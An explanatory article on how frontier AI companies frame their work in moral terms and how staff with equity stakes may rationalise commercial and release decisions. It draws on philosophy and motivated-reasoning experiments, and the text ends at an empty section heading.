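# Organisational ethical framing and moral rationalisation among AI company staff

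## What ethical framing is, and which decisions AI staff have to justify

Frontier companies, the firms that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, describe their work in moral terms. They tell recruits and staff that the technology could do humanity great good or great harm, and that it matters who builds it and how. The same staff decide whose money to take, when to release a model and how long to test it first. They owe colleagues and outsiders reasons for those decisions, and usually want reasons for themselves too. They express many of these reasons in the company's moral language. Some of the reasons will be good, but others will be rationalisations, meaning sincere moral reasoning that a person produces to support a conclusion she favours for other reasons.

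### The parts of an ethical frame

Ethical framing is the purpose, vocabulary and procedures through which an organisation tells its members what is morally at stake in their work.

The purpose is the organisation's stated reason for existing. In *Making AI systems you can rely on*, its introductory page, Anthropic gives its purpose as developing advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". The vocabulary is the set of stock phrases that staff can apply to everyday choices. Anthropic asks its people to "hold light and shade", which means keeping both the benefits and the dangers of AI in mind, and to start a "race to the top", in which developers compete to be the safest. In a meeting, an engineer who wants to beat a competitor's release can describe that ambition, perhaps correctly, as setting a standard for others to meet.

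Procedures require someone to apply the company's purpose to a particular case. Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* describes an internal council that reviews research, projects and collaborations against the company's AI principles, and another council, led by co-founder Shane Legg, that deals with extreme risks from future systems. A company can have a grand purpose but weak procedures. Anthropic tells staff that the mission is "the final arbiter in our decisions", but the statement of this value names no person or body to decide when colleagues disagree about what the mission requires.

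Ethical framing is easy to confuse with pay, law and publicity, which also shape how AI company staff behave. A pay incentive changes what a person gets out of a decision, while framing changes what she thinks the decision is about. Legal compliance starts from a duty that a government imposes. California, for example, requires developers of powerful AI to disclose what they do to avert catastrophes. An employee who writes the disclosure because the law requires it is complying with the law. If she writes it because she thinks the company owes the public that information, she is working within an ethical frame, though the document may be the same.

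Ethical framing is harder to distinguish from public relations, which addresses outsiders, because staff read the company website too. The best evidence that a frame is used inside a company is that managers present it to employees. OpenAI had staff sign an agreement that the company's duty to its Charter came before their own financial stake (OpenAI, 2019). *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’*, a profile in *Fortune* (Kahn, 2025), reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, holds regular company-wide addresses known as "Dario Vision Quests", where he explains the mission and particular strategy decisions. He told Kahn that early staff had shared an understanding of what AI could do, and that the company now has to teach it to newcomers.

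### How four companies state their purpose

OpenAI states on its *About* page that its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI systems generally smarter than humans, benefits all of humanity. In *Our principles*, chief executive Sam Altman (2026) added five principles: democratisation, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. He presents the future as a choice between a handful of companies controlling superintelligence and people holding that power themselves.

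The language goes back to OpenAI's launch, when it introduced itself as a non-profit research company "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" (OpenAI, 2015). In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI went further, declaring that its primary fiduciary duty, the duty to put another party's interests first, was to humanity. In the next sentence it said it expected to need substantial resources. A year later it set up a "capped-profit" company to raise billions for computing and staff. Investors and employees could earn a limited return, up to 100 times their money for the first investors, and the non-profit would own anything beyond that. Simon Willison, who compared the mission's wording year by year on his weblog, found the phrase about financial return still in place in 2020 and 2021, so OpenAI kept the non-profit vocabulary after it had moved away from non-profit financing. Today a non-profit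 foundation governs a for-profit public benefit corporation, a company legally committed to a stated public purpose alongside profit.

Amodei, his sister Daniela and five other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic around the turn of 2021. Kahn reports that they had left partly because they thought OpenAI put too much weight on commercial products and too little on safety. Anthropic's vocabulary reflects that disagreement. The company describes itself as "safety-first", and its phrase "race to the top" gives competition a moral purpose. Yet *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out the character Anthropic wants its Claude models to have, describes commercial success as "central to our mission" because it pays for research on frontier models and brings influence over policy and industry norms. OpenAI had argued similarly in its Charter that safety advocacy without leading technology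 would achieve too little. Despite their dispute over priorities, both companies tell their staff that the mission needs a strong business.

Google DeepMind, which combines DeepMind, a laboratory started in 2010, with the Google Brain research group, wants to "build AI responsibly to benefit humanity". It emphasises science more than its rivals do when describing itself. Its home page lists game-playing systems, protein structures and weather forecasts as the work behind the promise. Google's *Our AI Principles* adds the test that a deployment's likely overall benefits should "substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks". The result depends a good deal on who estimates the benefits.

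Meta presents its purpose as distributing AI widely. In Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, a letter of July 2025, its chief executive Mark Zuckerberg promised to bring superintelligence to everyone, so that people could direct it towards what they value in their own lives. Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, a longer letter of August 2026, treats a "balance of power" as the foundation of safety and argues that laboratories serving mainly companies and governments would tip that balance towards institutions. PPC Land's *Zuckerberg's 6,500-word AI letter never mentions advertising once* counted 23 uses of "balance of power" and none of "advertising", the business that brought Meta $59.36 billion in one quarter. The framing therefore omits Meta's advertising business, though Zuckerberg did explain how Meta would charge for computing power. The count is not evidence of what Meta's engineers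 believe.

What employees have moral reason to do depends on which of these purposes they accept. A Meta employee who accepts Zuckerberg's argument has a moral reason to release a capable model as widely as possible, while an Anthropic employee who accepts her company's account of the risks has one to hesitate before releasing the same model.

### Commercial, deployment and safety decisions

Commercial decisions concern whose money a company takes, whom it serves and how it earns revenue. Kahn recounts that in the summer of 2025 *Wired* published an internal message in which Amodei told employees why he was reluctantly seeking investment from Persian Gulf states. He wrote that "No bad person should ever profit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on. Because he conceded that the decision had a moral downside and still defended it, the message is unusually easy to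 assess. Readers can ask whether the company needed that money and what else it could have done.

Commercial choices are harder to judge when ethics and revenue favour the same decision. Amodei told Kahn that consumer companies tend to end up selling their users' attention to advertisers, which rewards addictive products, whereas selling to businesses aligns Anthropic's incentives with safety. Kahn also found that safety helps Anthropic win those business customers. The argument about advertising may well be sound, but because it also favours the company's most lucrative market, an observer cannot tell from it alone whether safety or sales did more to persuade the people who make it. Altman's principles raise the same difficulty. He attributes OpenAI's huge purchases of computing power, at a time of relatively small revenue, to a belief in universal prosperity. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines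 five principles* interprets the principles as a rationale for such moves and notes that Altman leaves out another route to decentralisation, a market of many competing providers. That is a fair criticism of his argument, but it does not establish that he adopted the belief to defend the spending.

The need for capital puts pressure on all of these choices. Interconnects' *AI Safety Culture Confronts Capitalism*, a commentary from autumn 2024, argued that safety-minded laboratories were drifting towards the habits of ordinary technology companies because the next models cost so much, and that the laboratories' culture had not changed. If so, staff can keep their convictions and still have to reconcile a growing number of decisions with them.

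Deployment decisions settle what to release, to whom and when. OpenAI's standard example is GPT-2, an early language model. Altman recalls that the company was nervous about releasing its weights, the learned numbers that let anyone who holds them run the model. He now calls the worry misplaced and credits the episode with leading OpenAI to "iterative deployment", which means releasing successive systems so that society can understand and adapt to each one before the next arrives. Holding a model back usually seems cautious, while releasing it seems to need defending. Under iterative deployment, delay also carries a safety risk, because people lose time to adapt. This argument has some merit, since public use reveals problems that a laboratory misses. But one early model that proved harmless is weak evidence about far stronger ones, and Altman expects periods when OpenAI will have to work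 with governments and other developers to solve serious safety problems before it goes further.

In a safety trade-off, staff decide how much time, money or usefulness to give up for more testing or protection. OpenAI worried early on, in its Charter, about a late race to AGI "without time for adequate safety precautions". A current example is Zuckerberg's proposal that laboratories give the government checkpoints (copies of a model saved partway through training) instead of waiting until training ends. Officials could then start looking for security weaknesses earlier, and he argues that users would wait hardly any longer for the product. It is unclear how well tests of an unfinished model predict the behaviour of the finished one.

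A single launch can involve all of these decisions. Customers may be waiting for the model, someone has to choose the date, and the date determines how many weeks testers have to test the model.

### What staff stand to gain

Employees of these companies usually receive part of their pay as equity, or ownership in the business, much of it as stock options. An option lets its holder buy a share at a fixed exercise price, so the gain per option is the market price minus the exercise price. Employees gain the right to keep the grant over time, a process called vesting. A common vesting schedule at American start-ups runs for four years and gives nothing to anyone who leaves in the first year.

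A hypothetical employee holds 10,000 options with an exercise price of $1.30, Anthropic's average for grants in 2024. Anthropic went public in November 2026 at $83 a share. At that price, each option is worth $81.70 and the whole grant $817,000 before tax. If half has vested, she would forfeit $408,500 by resigning. Each $10 change in the share price changes the value of her grant by $100,000.

Real holdings are often far larger. International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic IPO Makes Most of Its Workers Millionaires* puts the combined stake of about 5,300 employees at roughly $232 billion, or $44 million a head, though a few very large holdings raise that average. Option holders had $119 billion in paper gains at the end of September, of which $73 billion had vested. The other $46 billion depended on people staying. Administrative staff received options too. Estimates of how many people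 became rich vary with what is counted. Hill, a marketplace for private shares, estimates that 96 per cent of the staff hold more than $1 million. The research firm Sacra counts only vested equity and arrives at about 2,800 current and former employees. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, which relays a Reuters report, cites another Hill estimate that 598 employees other than the founders could hold at least $100 million each. Reuters could not independently verify that number or Sacra's.

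Employees cannot always turn vested equity into cash. Before the listing, Anthropic's employees depended on occasional buybacks. The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month* describes one in 2025 that let people with two years' service sell up to a fifth of their shares, to a limit of $2 million each. CNBC's *OpenAI ex-employees worry about company's control over their millions of dollars* reports that, in June 2024, OpenAI staff could sell their holdings only in sales that the company arranged about once a year, and that leavers who refused to sign its exit documents could not take part. Google DeepMind and Meta staff, by contrast, work for listed groups whose share prices depend on much besides the next model.

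Some of this gain may go to charity. Mint's *Anthropic IPO windfall* reports that Anthropic employees hired before 17 May 2024 can pledge up to half of their vested shares to charity, which the company matches three to one. Later hires can pledge a quarter, matched one to one. An employee who has pledged half her shares has an unselfish reason to want a high share price, but she still has a stake in the company's success, and so in any conclusion that favours it.

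AI companies also offer staff more than money. On its *Careers* page, Google DeepMind promises recruits the best work of their lives and a chance to improve billions of other people's lives. In International Business Times UK's *Anthropic IPO Makes 5,100 Staff Millionaires on Paper*, Hill's chief executive, Andrew Benson, links Anthropic's very low turnover to what staff knew they would forfeit by leaving. Kahn credits the mission with helping Anthropic keep people while Meta was reportedly offering some researchers hundreds of millions of dollars. Low turnover is consistent with both explanations, so it is hard to tell from outside how much each reward matters.

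### An invented release decision

In this invented case, a frontier company has a new model almost ready. Its safety testers ask the release team for six weeks to run long trials in which the model works unsupervised for days, and to have outside specialists try to get it to help with cyberattacks. The launch date leaves two weeks, enough for the automated tests and a short session with the specialists. The team expects a rival to launch first if it waits. The team's members own equity in the company, some of it unvested.

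A member who wants to keep the release date could defend it in business terms. She could say that two large customers will choose a supplier this month, and that if the rival's product is on sale and the company's is not, the company will lose them for years.

She could also argue for releasing the model in safety terms. She could say that the automated tests cover the worst dangers, and that the company can start with a few hundred customers, watch what they do and withdraw the model if something goes wrong. She could add that the company would learn more this way than from four more weeks in the laboratory.

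Or she could appeal to the mission. She could argue that the rival tests less than her company does, and that if the rival takes the lead, its habits will become the industry's and her company will lose the standing to argue for better ones.

Any of these could be true, and her colleagues could check each against different facts. The business case depends on whether the customers would leave. For the safety case, they could look up what the later weeks of testing found in earlier models, and ask whether a withdrawal would come in time to prevent harm. The mission case is the hardest to check before the launch date, because it depends on a forecast of how an industry would respond to a four-week delay.

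A colleague who wants the full six weeks could use the same vocabularies. They could argue that business customers pay for reliability, and that a public failure would drive away more of them than a late start would. They could also argue that the long trials are meant to find faults that a small group of customers might not notice in time, and that a company hoping to start a race to the top on safety could begin by letting its testers finish.

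## How a rationalisation differs from a reason

On the invented release team, people on both sides can use the company's moral language, so a listener cannot tell from the wording alone who is rationalising. Philosophers who study rationalisation look instead at how a person came to accept her reasons.

### What makes a justification a rationalisation

In *Rationalization in Moral and Philosophical Thought*, Schwitzgebel and Ellis (2016) describe a person who first favours a conclusion because of something that is no evidence for it, such as self-interest, and then looks for a justification. The same influence biases her search, but the justification she settles on does not mention it. In their example, a newspaper seller gives Dana a $20 bill in her change instead of a $1 bill. She justifies keeping it by telling herself that a man who cannot count change should not be selling newspapers,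 that some of the papers he sold her last week were wet, and that almost everyone keeps extra change. If she had seen a stranger receive the money, she would have thought it plainly wrong to keep it.

Schwitzgebel and Ellis credit Audi (1985), in *Rationalization and rationality*, among others, with the older, broad view that rationalising involves a difference between the justification a person offers and what really explains her action or attitude. Schwitzgebel's own earlier definition, in the blog post *A Theory of Rationalization* (2015), also depended on that difference. The later account keeps this condition and adds the biased search, which matters because the difference can be innocent. An experienced safety tester may distrust a model before she can say why, and find the fault an hour later. If her hunches are reliable, she had good grounds for her distrust even before she could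 explain it.

These definitions assume that a person's real reason is whatever caused her belief. *Reasons, rationalization, and rationality* rejects that assumption and holds that a reason is hers if she endorses the argument that leads from it to the belief. On that view, a release manager who endorses the safety argument believes in the launch for safety reasons, even if her equity first led her to that belief. Her colleagues would still want to know how carefully she examined the argument before endorsing it.

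In *Rationalization as performative pretense*, D'Cruz (2014) argues that rationalisers have some awareness of what they are doing. His main example comes from Jane Austen's *Sense and Sensibility*. John Dashwood has promised his dying father to look after his half-sisters, and he plans to give them £3,000. His wife Fanny objects that they are related to him only by half blood and that their own little boy would lose the money. John recalls that his father named no sum. By the end, the couple have agreed that the promise requires only neighbourly help. They weigh evidence, and several of their claims are true, but D'Cruz argues that they are too clever not to see how far these claims fall short of the conclusion. In his view, they pretend to be finding out what they owe and do not attend to the fact that they are pretending.

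According to D'Cruz, rationalisers' techniques include bringing in considerations that only look relevant, treating weak reasons as conclusive, and relying on claims that are hard to check. Someone on the release team might cite the rival's marketing budget, which has no bearing on whether two weeks of testing are enough. They might also treat a clean automated test as conclusive when it is only a weak reason. The mission case for an early launch relies on a forecast that nobody can check in time.

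D'Cruz supports his view with two observations: people despise such reasoning rather than pity it, and someone whose rationalisation collapses often feels she knew it was flimsy all along. Neither is strong evidence, because people also blame carelessness, and hindsight makes many mistakes look obvious. Schwitzgebel and Ellis think a person can believe she is weighing everything evenly and have no idea how biased she is. One of D'Cruz's students argued that vegetarianism was immoral because plant-eating animals would starve, and a classmate only had to ask, "Is that really what you think?" The same question might work on a release manager if D'Cruz is right, but if Schwitzgebel and Ellis are right, she may well sincerely answer yes.

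### Lies, hypocrisy, excuses and later explanations

Schwitzgebel and Ellis do not count lying as rationalisation, because a rationaliser must accept, at least weakly and for a time, that her justification supports her belief. A manager who tells the board that the automated tests cover the worst dangers, when she knows that they miss them, is lying rather than rationalising.

D'Cruz (2014), in *Rationalization, Evidence, and Pretense*, compares rationalisers with bullshitters in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense. Frankfurt's example is an orator who praises the founders of the United States to seem patriotic and does not much care what his audience believes about history. An executive who recites the company mission to seem principled, regardless of how it bears on the launch date, is doing something similar. D'Cruz thinks rationalisers do this to themselves as well as to others.

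Hypocrisy is professing a standard and not keeping to it. A manager who says rivals should test their models for six weeks, but tests her own for only two, may be a hypocrite who knows the cases are alike. Or she may have persuaded herself that two weeks is enough because her company has a careful culture, in which case she could be rationalising too.

Staff who excuse a release admit that it was wrong but ask for less blame, as in "We should have tested for longer, but the board had already fixed the date," whereas staff who justify it claim that it was right. Either an excuse or a justification can be a rationalisation, for instance when people come to believe that they had no choice when they had one.

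Someone who approves a launch based on long experience and writes down her reasons afterwards may be explaining her decision rather than rationalising it, even if she looked for evidence on only one side. Schwitzgebel and Ellis imagine a study by an ice-cream manufacturers' group which finds that eating large amounts of ice cream adds three years to life. A reader who looks for a flaw in the study is biased against it, but has good grounds for the bias and is not rationalising. The same is true of a tester who looks for a flaw in a supplier's claim of perfect security.

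### The counterfactual test

Schwitzgebel and Ellis suggest two ways of detecting a rationalisation. One is to ask whether the person would have stayed about as confident if the justification had not been available. The other is to ask whether she would still have found the justification sufficient if she had no preference. A more demanding version of the second test is to ask whether her conclusion would change if she stood to gain from the opposite answer and the evidence stayed the same.

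Suppose a member of the release team expects an early launch to raise the value of her unvested equity, and she argues that launching in two weeks serves the company's mission. Now suppose instead that her shares vest only if the company goes a year without a serious incident, so she gains more by waiting, while the test results, the customers and the rival stay the same. If she would now doubt that anyone could predict how the industry would respond to a four-week delay, her stake has been affecting how much proof she demands. The change would not show which of her two answers was sound, because a stake in delay can also distort judgement.

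Nobody can run this test on a real person, so her colleagues need substitutes. They can ask whether she would accept the same argument from the rival's engineers, who may believe that her company is the careless one. They can also tell her that the two large customers have agreed to wait, and see whether she gives up the date or moves on to another argument. Moving on would not prove that she was rationalising, because someone with three sound reasons still has two after losing one. Schwitzgebel and Ellis make a similar reservation about their own tests, noting that even strongly motivated people sometimes drop a conclusion when they cannot find a passable argument for it, and that a habitual rationaliser sometimes finds a good one.

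She could ask herself the question, but her answer would not be very reliable. People tend to think they are less biased than others, and Schwitzgebel and Ellis warn that someone who looks for bias in her own reasoning and finds none may become more confident as a result. Being clever or trained in ethics probably does not help. Ellis (2018), in a blog post with Schwitzgebel, reports experiments in which professional philosophers were at least as likely as other people to adopt principles that fitted judgements the experimenters had manipulated.

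### A true belief and a mixed motive

Suppose the team launches after two weeks, and the testers later finish the long trials and find nothing serious. The member who wanted the early date was right. But if her equity would have led her to the same conclusion whatever the trials were going to find, she was still rationalising and was right by luck.

Although she started out biased, she can later find fully satisfactory grounds for the same belief, which Schwitzgebel and Ellis call "basis shifting". If she learns from the records of earlier models that the later weeks of testing never revealed a serious fault in a comparable system, those records can become her reason. Otherwise the original mistake can spread to later judgements. In Schwitzgebel and Ellis's example, Dana later sees Julio keep extra change at a café and infers that he is doing nothing wrong because she did nothing wrong. The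 inference is not a rationalisation, though it starts from one. Similarly, a new colleague with no equity could cite the first launch as a precedent for the next, reason correctly from it and still inherit the error.

Mixed motives are probably more common than pure ones. A team member may want the money and have decent evidence that early release is safe. Suppose she is 80 per cent confident that two weeks of testing are enough, but would have been 65 per cent confident without the equity (both figures are invented). She might favour the launch either way, so a test of her conclusion alone could miss the effect. But if the company launches only when its reviewers are at least 75 per cent confident, the equity has changed her vote. Schwitzgebel and Ellis hesitate to call a small excess of confidence a full rationalisation, and see no sharp line where one begins. They also warn that a small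 excess can be dangerous when someone is deciding, say, whether to convict a defendant.

A mixed motive may also affect only one part of an otherwise honest inquiry. D'Cruz describes a detective who thoroughly follows every lead except those that point to his own son. A reviewer could check every test result with the same care and never ask whether the outside specialists had enough time.

### Whether rationalising can be useful

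Cushman (2020), in *Rationalization is rational*, asks why people make up reasons for their actions after the fact and then adopt them. He argues that habit, instinct and social norms guide much of what people do, and that these contain information people may never have put into words. When a person works out what beliefs and desires would have made her action sensible, she can recover some of that information and use it next time. Cushman calls this a "useful fiction". The beliefs did not produce the action, but adopting them may improve her later reasoning. For example, a tester who always runs long trials because her first manager did might say that she runs them because short trials miss slow failures. That was not her original reason, but the habit may have survived because long trials catch those failures.

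Summers (2017), in *Post hoc ergo propter hoc*, defends rationalisation on different grounds, and argues that because rationalisers are sincere, they feel some pressure to be consistent with the reasons they have given. This helps them work out which reasons are good. If a manager defends a short test by saying that the company can withdraw the model, her colleagues can hold her to that claim.

Critics dispute that the benefit comes from accuracy. In a reply to Cushman, Sarnecka argues that rationalising sometimes improves decisions by making beliefs less accurate, and that its main advantage is to make people predictable and so more attractive as partners. *Rationalization is a suboptimal defense mechanism associated with clinical and forensic problems* (2020) cites research linking rationalisation with poorer emotional development and with antisocial behaviour from shoplifting to murder.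 This evidence shows only an association, mostly concerns conduct unlike that of ordinary office life, and does not refute the claim that people sometimes learn from the reasons they invent.

Cushman's argument is most convincing for habits that have been tested over a long time, and much less so for beliefs that come from owning shares. A wish for the share price to rise contains no hidden information about whether a new model is safe, and companies have little experience of releasing models like it. Schwitzgebel and Ellis accept that rationalising can make people happier, and that a community may gain from passionate advocates of unlikely views. They still think the harm to knowledge outweighs these benefits, because people become overconfident and shield the real basis of their beliefs from criticism. If a colleague refutes an employee's stated reason for an early launch, the employee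 still owns the shares, so the belief is likely to survive.

### The debunking argument

A debunking argument holds that a belief deserves less confidence because of what caused it. Applied to AI companies, the argument is that staff believe their work is good because they gain from believing it, and that people would hold a belief with that kind of cause whether or not it was true. On this argument, staff should be less confident that their work is good, and so should anyone who relies on their word.

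Believing in the mission gives staff comfort but no extra money. Their shares vest whether they believe in it or not, and a cynic who keeps quiet gets the same amount. But someone who thinks her work is good can stay and collect her shares with a clear conscience. Ellis, again with Schwitzgebel, compares rationalisation to crime because both require a motive and an opportunity. Ethical questions provide the opportunity, since they rarely have answers that anyone can prove wrong.

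Self-selection is a serious objection to the claim that staff hold the belief because they gain from it. Many people join an AI company because they already think that careful developers should build the technology. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over its approach to safety, before they had any shares in Anthropic. A financial stake cannot have caused a belief that came before it, but it may still sustain the belief by making an employee slower to notice evidence against it. Experiments on biased belief give some evidence of how often that happens. Self-selection also reassures outsiders less than it reassures the employee, because a company that hires only people who approve of its work will have a staff who approve of it, even if the work is bad and money has never influenced any of them.

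The claim that these beliefs do not track the truth is weakest where there is independent evidence. If outside testers with no shares in the company find that a safeguard stops most attempts to misuse a model, it hardly matters why the staff believed in it. Schwitzgebel and Ellis give the example of a chemist who dreamed of the structure of benzene, which other chemists could still judge on its merits. They doubt that moral arguments are as easy to judge, especially in a community whose members share the same bias. Few people could check whether the world is better off because a particular company exists. Even on such questions, people with a stake in the answer can still judge honestly. Schwitzgebel and Ellis mention philosophers whom Peter Singer persuaded that well-off people should give away most of their wealth, and who presumably would have preferred to keep it.

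Critics of AI companies have stakes too. An academic may have built a reputation on warnings about AI, a campaign group needs donors, and a former employee may hold a grudge or work for a competitor. Anyone who uses the debunking argument against staff has to apply it to these critics as well. Schwitzgebel and Ellis note that quickly assuming other people are rationalising can itself be a rationalisation for ignoring them. But the two sides may not have equal stakes. The invented employee who would forfeit $408,500 by resigning has more to lose by changing her mind than most academics do.

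The argument therefore supports being somewhat less confident in the claims that outsiders cannot check, but it does not show how much less. Applying a correction is also harder than accepting one. D'Cruz retells a story from the philosopher Adam Elga, who read research showing that most people overrate themselves and concluded that he probably did too. But he stopped applying the correction as soon as he had dinner to make or a paper to write.

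### What staff testimony is worth

Outsiders can estimate the correction by asking how often staff would call their work beneficial if it were, and how often if it were not. Bayes' rule then gives the change in confidence:

odds after hearing the statement = odds before × (chance of the statement if the work is beneficial ÷ chance of it if the work is not)

The figures in this example are invented. A listener thinks at first that the work is as likely to be beneficial as not. Staff without a stake would call it beneficial with probability 0.95 if it was, and 0.2 if it was not. Hearing them call it beneficial therefore raises the listener's odds to 0.95/0.2, or 4.75 to 1, which is a probability of about 83 per cent. If a stake raises the 0.2 to 0.8, the odds are only about 1.19 to 1, or 54 per cent. The table also shows what happens when an employee says the work is not beneficial, assuming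 that everyone says one or the other.

| Employee's stake | Her verdict on the work | Chance of that verdict if the work is beneficial | Chance if it is not | Listener's confidence that the work is beneficial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Beneficial | 0.95 | 0.20 | 83% |
| Large | Beneficial | 0.95 | 0.80 | 54% |
| None | Not beneficial | 0.05 | 0.80 | 6% |
| Large | Not beneficial | 0.05 | 0.20 | 20% |

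Bias weakens testimony without supporting the opposite claim. If staff had a 95 per cent chance of praising their work whether or not it was beneficial, a listener who began 50 per cent confident that it was beneficial should stay at 50 per cent after hearing their praise. Praise would count against the work only if staff were more likely to give it when the work was bad. A critic who shows that employees have a large stake has therefore given a reason to discount much of their praise, but still needs separate evidence that the work does harm.

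The calculation is the same if hiring, rather than money, accounts for the 0.8. Agreement among employees is also weaker evidence than their number suggests, because they passed the same hiring process, own the same shares and talk to one another every day. If ten employees with a large stake had each judged independently, their agreement would raise the listener's confidence to about 85 per cent. Without that independence, it should raise it less.

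Testimony against the speaker's interest can be stronger evidence than testimony that serves it. In the table, praise from an employee with a large stake changes the listener's estimate that the work is beneficial by 4 percentage points, whereas her criticism changes it by 30. On these figures, her criticism is still weaker evidence than a disinterested person's, because the stake also silences people who have good grounds to complain. It would be stronger if the stake deterred mistaken criticism even more than justified criticism. Suppose that employees with a large stake criticise beneficial work with probability 0.01 instead of 0.05, because they check carefully before saying something that could cost them money. Their criticism would then lower the listener's estimate to about 5 per cent, slightly below the 6 per cent that follows from a disinterested employee's.

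A resignation can be testimony of this kind if the person gives up money and explains why they left. Its weight depends on what they give up and what they gain. It should count for more if they forfeit unvested shares and have no job to go to than if they leave with their shares vested to join a competitor.

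## How a personal stake changes what people believe

The more a personal stake can change sincere beliefs, the less weight an employee's praise for her own work deserves. This change can happen through what psychologists call motivated reasoning, in which people search for, weigh or remember evidence in ways that favour the conclusion they want. The result can be a self-serving belief, which someone holds, or holds more strongly, because holding it benefits her. In experiments, a few dollars can be enough to change what people believe, though they seldom end up believing something the evidence plainly rules out.

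### From a stake to a sincere belief

In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, Kunda (1990) reviewed several decades of experiments and, to explain them, proposed that people who want a particular answer try to build a case for it that would persuade a neutral observer. In her account, they accept the answer only if they succeed, and they think they have been objective because they weighed evidence along the way.

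A personal stake first affects which question someone asks. Somebody who wants to launch a model is likely to ask whether it is ready, while somebody who wants to delay it is likely to ask what could go wrong. Kunda suggests that ordinary habits of thought may then bias the answer, because people who test an idea tend to look for cases that fit it. In one experiment she describes, participants read a detailed account of a stranger's behaviour. Several days later, some judged whether the stranger suited a job for an extravert, and others judged suitability for an introvert's job. Each group recalled more facts that fitted its own job and rated the stranger as better suited to it, although nobody had anything to gain.

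For a personal stake to change a belief, the evidence also has to allow more than one reading. People are more likely to rate themselves above average on vague traits than on precise ones, and less likely to do so when experimenters define the trait for them. "Safe" and "responsible" are also vague, so a team that has not agreed beforehand what a safe model is can choose a definition that its own model meets.

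People then search their memory selectively. Kunda and two colleagues led some students to believe that introverts do better in life and others that extraverts do. When asked to recall episodes from their own past, the students who had heard that introversion was desirable recalled more introverted episodes and produced them faster. A release manager recalling earlier launches might similarly think first of the ones that went well.

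People also demand more proof of unwelcome claims. In another experiment that Kunda reports, participants read a detailed description of a study of caffeine and disease. Some read that caffeine made the disease worse, and others read that caffeine slowed it. Heavy coffee drinkers were harder to convince when the study found harm, and people who consumed little caffeine were harder to convince when it found a benefit. Those who disliked the conclusion listed fewer strengths in the study's methods and rated its sample and measurements as less sound, though they could still tell its stronger features from its weaker ones.

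A personal stake can change what people sincerely believe, but only within limits. Klein and Kunda told students that they would play a history quiz with a man who had just scored full marks in a practice round. Students who expected to play against him rated his ability lower than those who expected to be his partner. They also attributed more of his score to luck and gave higher estimates of how well the average student would do, yet they still rated him above average. Similarly, an engineer with a lot of equity could probably persuade herself that a doubtful test result was reassuring, but would struggle to if the model failed every test.

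Wanting to be right does not reliably stop a personal stake from changing what people believe. People who expect to defend a judgement to others usually think harder and make fewer hasty mistakes, at least when they do not mind which answer is correct. When they do mind, Kunda suspected, they might put the extra effort into building a better case for the answer they want, though nobody had seriously tested this when she wrote. She also describes experiments in which people who were told to be unbiased still judged unwelcome research more harshly. They did not do so when asked how they would have judged the same study if its results had been the opposite, a question close to the counterfactual test.

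Kunda thought there was strong evidence that people tend to reach the conclusions they want to reach. She was less sure that they do this by searching their memories selectively, and called that part of her case "by no means ironclad".

### Judging what is fair

*Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1995) studied how a personal stake affects the judgement of people who have all read the same documents. Pairs of students received the papers from a lawsuit in which an injured motorcyclist claimed $100,000 from a car driver. One student in each pair, chosen at random, played the motorcyclist, and the other played the driver. Each student privately wrote down what they thought was a fair settlement and guessed what a judge who had read the same papers had awarded. A close guess earned a bonus, so students had a reason to guess honestly. The pairs then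 bargained for real money, and both sides lost some of it if they delayed or went to trial.

Half of the 94 pairs learned their roles before they read the papers. In those pairs, the motorcyclist's guess at the award was on average $18,555 higher than the driver's, and 28 per cent of the pairs failed to settle. The other half learned their roles after reading. Their guesses differed by $6,936, and only 6 per cent failed to settle. All the students knew their roles by the time they guessed, so most of the gap came from having a side while reading. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, likewise conclude from their own and their colleagues' studies that the bias comes from selective evaluation of information.

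Employees who own equity know which side they are on before they read any test report, like the students who learned their roles first.

The review also covers a field study of experienced people with real money at stake. The researchers asked leaders of teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania which nearby districts were comparable to their own, a comparison both sides used to argue about pay. Teachers in the districts the unions listed earned on average $711 more than those in the districts the boards listed, and strikes were more common where the two lists differed more. This evidence is weaker than the experiment's because the leaders may have chosen their lists for tactical reasons, and bad relations in a district could have caused both the different lists and the strikes.

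### Choosing not to find out

A person can also protect a comfortable belief by not collecting the evidence. In *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (2007), Dana, Weber and Kuang asked people to choose between two payments. Option A gave the chooser $6 and a stranger $1, while option B gave them $5 each. When choosers could see both amounts, 5 of 19 (26 per cent) took A. In a second version, a coin toss had decided whether A would leave the stranger with $1 or $5, and choosers could click a button to find out for free. About half did not click. Among choosers for whom A did leave the stranger with $1, 10 of 16 (63 per cent) took it, though both of these groups were small.

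Larson and Capra (2009), in a comment also called *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, tested whether people had stayed ignorant because they could not be bothered to click. They had each chooser open one of two folders, so that looking and not looking were equally easy, and arranged the payments so that even the experimenters could not tell who had chosen what. Selfish choices rose from 22 per cent to 78 per cent, and 53 per cent of choosers opened the folder that hid the stranger's payment. The study was even smaller than the original, with 54 students, only half of whom made choices.

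Later researchers have repeated the experiment many times. *Ignorance by choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023) combined 56 treatment effects from 6,531 participants and found that 40 per cent avoided the information. People chose generously 15.6 percentage points less often when they could avoid the information than when they received it automatically. The effect is well established, though much smaller than the first two studies suggested.

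Why people avoid the information is less clear. In *Information Avoidance and Image Concerns*, Exley and Kessler (2021) repeated the experiment but had some participants choose between payments to two strangers, with no money of their own at stake. These participants had no selfishness to hide from themselves, yet about 55 per cent of them avoided the information in the first study, compared with 67 per cent of those who stood to gain. Across four studies, the wish to protect one's image accounted for between 19 and 34 per cent of the avoidance. Much of the rest seems to have come from inattention, confusion or laziness. In a version where nobody's interests conflicted, avoidance fell from 47 to 25 per cent when people had to decide explicitly whether to look.

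This is a useful caution for anyone judging an AI company. A reviewer who never asks what the later weeks of testing found in earlier models may be avoiding an unwelcome answer, but she may just as easily be busy. She also has a better excuse than the laboratory participants, who needed only a click to get their information, because getting hers might take four weeks.

### Choosing a principle to fit the case

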